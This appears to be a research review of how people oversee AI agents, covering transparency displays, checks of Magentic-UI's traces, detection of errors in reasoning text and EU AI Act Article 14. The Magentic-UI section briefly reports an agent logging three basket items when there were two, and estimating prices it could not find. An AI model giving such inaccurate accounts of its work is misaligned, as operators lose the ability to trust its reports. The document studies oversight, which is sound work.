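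Four possible benefits need to be measured separately. An operator may be *satisfied* with a display, *trust* the agent, *understand* what it is doing, or *perform* better by accepting its right actions and stopping its wrong ones. The surveys that compared explanations with and without preferences mostly measured satisfaction. The audits with natural language autoencoders measured performance, but the auditor was an AI agent.

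### Supervising unmanned vehicles

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the three-level model on participants who acted as operators of a group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. Participants also received messages about the commander's intent, patrol reports and the state of the vehicles. Everyone completed eight missions with each of three displays. The agent's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because of information from outside the agent, such as the commander's intent.

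The simplest display showed only the plans. Another added the agent's reasons, such as a vehicle's speed and sensor coverage. The fullest also showed uncertainty, for example that fog might affect a vehicle's speed. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department's research arm, reports the rates of correct decisions. The figures for the simplest display can be calculated from the increases it gives.

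| Display | Accepted the agent's plan when it was right | Rejected the agent's plan when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Showing the agent's reasons helped people decide correctly both when the agent was right and when it was wrong. Showing its uncertainty helped them reject wrong plans but made no significant difference when the agent was right. Response time and workload did not differ between the displays.

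With five right plans and three wrong ones, the simplest display gives an average of

$$5 \times 0.76 + 3 \times 0.55 = 5.45$$

correct decisions out of eight. A person who accepted every recommendation would get five, so these participants gained little from using their own judgement. With the fullest display, the average rises to about 6.9.

This is some of the best evidence that showing an agent's reasons can improve supervision, but the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. A language model's account of its reasons may not be. Even with the fullest display, people accepted about one in five wrong plans.

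Bhaskara reviewed four other sets of experiments, whose results were less consistent. In one by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy while an agent suggested route changes. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. This benefit disappeared when the display also gave the time of the report. Bhaskara suggests that too much information may have made people complacent.

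In that experiment, people made the fewest wrong acceptances with the display that showed only reasons, but they also gave it the lowest scores for trust and usability. A company that chose a display based on operators' preferences would have rejected the safest option.

Selkowitz and colleagues measured understanding directly by pausing a simulation of a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers and asking participants about the robot's status, reasoning and predicted outcomes. A display that included predicted outcomes improved answers about the reasoning and the outcomes. Adding information about uncertainty did not improve them further. It did help Mercado's participants, perhaps because they had to decide whether to reject a plan. The displays in the two studies also presented uncertainty quite differently.

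### Watching a robot's plan

People without training can also learn from a live view of an agent's plan. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, used a small robot on tracks that searched an area for humans. Its program had six "drives" in order of priority. One made the robot avoid obstacles, and another made it sleep to save its battery. Another made it move and flash its lights when it sensed heat, to encourage any person nearby to keep moving so that it could confirm they were there.

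A screen showed the drives and highlighted each one as it became active. The program controlling the robot sent this information as it ran, so the display was faithful in the same way as the beliefs in SEMAS. The researchers did not explain the display to the observers.

In one experiment, 45 people watched a video of the robot, about half of them with the display. In another, 55 visitors to a science centre watched the real robot with the display either on or off. Afterwards they described in their own words what the robot was doing and why. A researcher who didn't know each person's group scored the answers.

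| Measure | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the description, video | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Accuracy of the description, real robot | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective, video | 68% | 74% |
| Said they understood the robot's objective, real robot | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking, video | 36% | 65% |

Accuracy nearly doubled in both experiments. People who saw the display scored little more than half of the 6 marks available for the video. The two accuracy scores may not be directly comparable because the second experiment also counted a question about why the robot sometimes stopped.

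People's belief that they understood the robot was a poor guide to whether they did. In the video experiment, 68 per cent of those without the display said they understood the robot's objective, although their average score was below a third of the maximum. The display greatly improved observers' descriptions but had no significant effect on how many claimed to understand. Some observers with science or engineering degrees still made up elaborate purposes for the robot, such as building a 3D map of the room.

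A spoken account may work as well as a screen. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot say aloud which behaviour it was selecting, and found an improvement comparable to that from the visual display. Speech could help someone who is near a robot and can't look at a monitor.

These people observed the robot without operating it, and explained what they had seen but didn't have to predict its next action or stop a wrong one. The robot also had only six drives, all written by its designers, whereas a language model has no such list to display.

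### Checking what a language-model agent did

The experiments closest to the invoice operator's job are by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026). *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* studies Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser, runs code and handles files. It displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

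In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Of the 12 final answers, 10 were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, but only half of the participants noticed. Those who noticed didn't get the right answer either. One participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

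Another participant believed an incorrect entry in the agent's log. The agent had recorded putting three items in a shopping basket, but the basket contained two. An operator can read every entry and still be misled if the entries come from the agent's own account and not from the tool that carried out the action.

**A wrong result can be hard to notice when the process is reasonable.** In the second study, participants judged whether the agent's finished answer was correct. They could still consult the long trace, and they also received one of three summaries. A flowchart showed the sequence of actions. A "citation" summary justified the answer in text, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for the answer and the assumptions the agent had made.

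| Summary | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% |
| Citation | 52% | 83% |
| Specification | 65% | 100% |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process had looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread one web page, and a flowchart of the plan won't show the misreading. A graph of labelled reasoning steps can mislead in the same way, because a step labelled "check the ledger" looks equally good whether or not the agent read the right line.

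The comparison between summaries is only suggestive, because each summary came with different tasks, some of which may have been harder. Participants also took longest with the specification. As in the convoy experiment, what people liked differed from what they thought would help them check answers. On average, they ranked the original trace last for overall preference but first for checking.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the specification. Participants checked answers faster with it than with the ordinary trace, but caught no more errors. The interface marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked it to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong, and the agent ran on GPT-5.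 The counts in the table are calculated from the published averages.

| Result | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| All correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time taken to catch one | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface saved time, but participants caught as many errors as they did with the ordinary trace. The two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers that people had rejected when using the ordinary trace. When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface that the answer was right, though the size of this effect is very uncertain because there were so few participants. Participants could also use the browser to do the task themselves, which may have made the two interfaces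 look more alike than they would in everyday use.

The ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's reasoning and ticked any requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was wrong. This was a realistic choice, since an automatic checklist could easily make the same mistake. For the invoice agent, a tick beside "No earlier payment" should depend on the result of a search in the bank's records, not on the agent's claim that it looked.

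Participants also asked to see what the agent had *not* done, such as sources it hadn't opened and information it had looked for without success. In the record of the second payment, for example, the most important fact is that the agent didn't search for an earlier payment. A list of completed actions can't draw attention to that omission, but an accountability plan like the one Naja and colleagues proposed could.

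### Finding mistakes in reasoning text

*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed nine experienced users, and eight said they sometimes or often read a model's reasoning text to check it. Even so, they may not notice mistakes in it.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this with 800 people recruited online. Each person saw a picture and a description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and a step-by-step explanation. The researchers left some explanations intact and altered others by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

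| Explanation | Share who reported an error | Average trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers noticed most contradictions and inventions but missed about 60 per cent of the omissions. This is a problem because Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common kind of error in unedited reasoning from six models that process images and text. Readers in the experiment could at least compare the explanation with the picture. If the invoice agent relied on the supplier's email without mentioning it, the operator might see nothing on the screen that pointed to the omission.

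Confident phrases in the explanation, such as "it is evident that", reduced the odds of people reporting an error by about 39 per cent compared with neutral wording. They had no detectable effect on trust or agreement, so a survey about trust would not have detected the harm.

Trust correlated with agreement at 0.82, and people who trusted the system more were less likely to have reported an error. Park and colleagues suggest that people who agree with a verdict examine the reasoning less. The reverse is also possible, since noticing an error gives someone a good reason to disagree and to trust the system less. Moral verdicts are also a hard case because readers often have no agreed answer to check them against, whereas an operator can check whether the bank has paid an invoice.

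A reader may also misunderstand reasoning that contains no mistake. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title by asking people which of four earlier steps had caused a later one. In one example, a model works out how far a man runs in a week, and participants have to pick the step whose removal would change the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters". Each participant answered 50 such questions, with bonuses for high scores, and the researchers avoided trick options.

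This comes close to testing whether people can predict a model's behaviour, which the experiments on errors did not do. It also matters for how an operator should use reasoning text. When the invoice agent writes "The ledger shows no payment" and then "I should pay", a reader naturally assumes the first sentence led to the second. Resampling, the method Bogdan and colleagues used, can test that assumption. A display could then show the measured links so that the operator doesn't have to guess them from the sentence order.

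### When trust and decisions come apart

People who trust a model less may still be no more careful with its answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that breaks a language model's answers about research papers into separate claims and links them to evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model significantly less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but how much they relied on its answers and how confident they felt did not change significantly. One possible reason is that several participants were short of time and did little editing, so they may have left answers uncorrected even when they noticed weak support.

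Other results are more favourable. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust a given party, with and without explanations written by a language model. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29 per cent and their confidence by 25 per cent. This is a benefit if the model is usually right. But people can improve their average accuracy by following a good adviser, so the result doesn't show that they would have rejected a bad explanation.

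*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites controlled studies in which explanations made people rely more on AI advice without improving the decisions that people and AI made together. In other studies, citations increased trust even when they gave weak support. "Cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a problem before they can accept the advice, may reduce overreliance, but it takes effort. For instance, the invoice agent's software could prompt the operator to look up earlier payments to the supplier before it shows the agent's reasons. Doing this for every invoice would remove much of the benefit of having an agent, so a company might reserve it for large or unusual payments.

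### What the standard and the law ask for

IEEE 7001 is a voluntary standard for the transparency of autonomous systems from the IEEE, an international association of engineers. It treats transparency as something that different people need in different forms, and has separate scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5. For users, the levels are roughly these:

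| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | Documentation of how the system behaves |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A brief explanation of the latest action, on request |
| 4 | An answer to "What would you do if…?", on request |
| 5 | A continuous explanation, adapted to the user's needs |

MYCIN's WHY command resembles level 3, and a counterfactual explanation would answer the kind of question in level 4. The standard doesn't require every system to reach the same level. Its levels describe what a system provides, so a high level doesn't guarantee that operators will catch more mistakes. The experiments above suggest that a continuous explanation could even make some operators too confident.

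Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight more directly, but only for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in areas such as employment, education and credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

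Under the Act's original timetable, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules.

Article 14 does not specify a display or a minimum share of errors that people must catch. A provider could show every reason and add a stop button, and operators might still miss nearly half of the agent's mistakes, as Grunde-McLaughlin's participants did. To measure this, the provider would have to put known errors into realistic tasks and count how many the operators stop. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that pays suppliers' invoices probably wouldn't, so whether its operator gets a useful display would depend mainly on the company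 that uses it.
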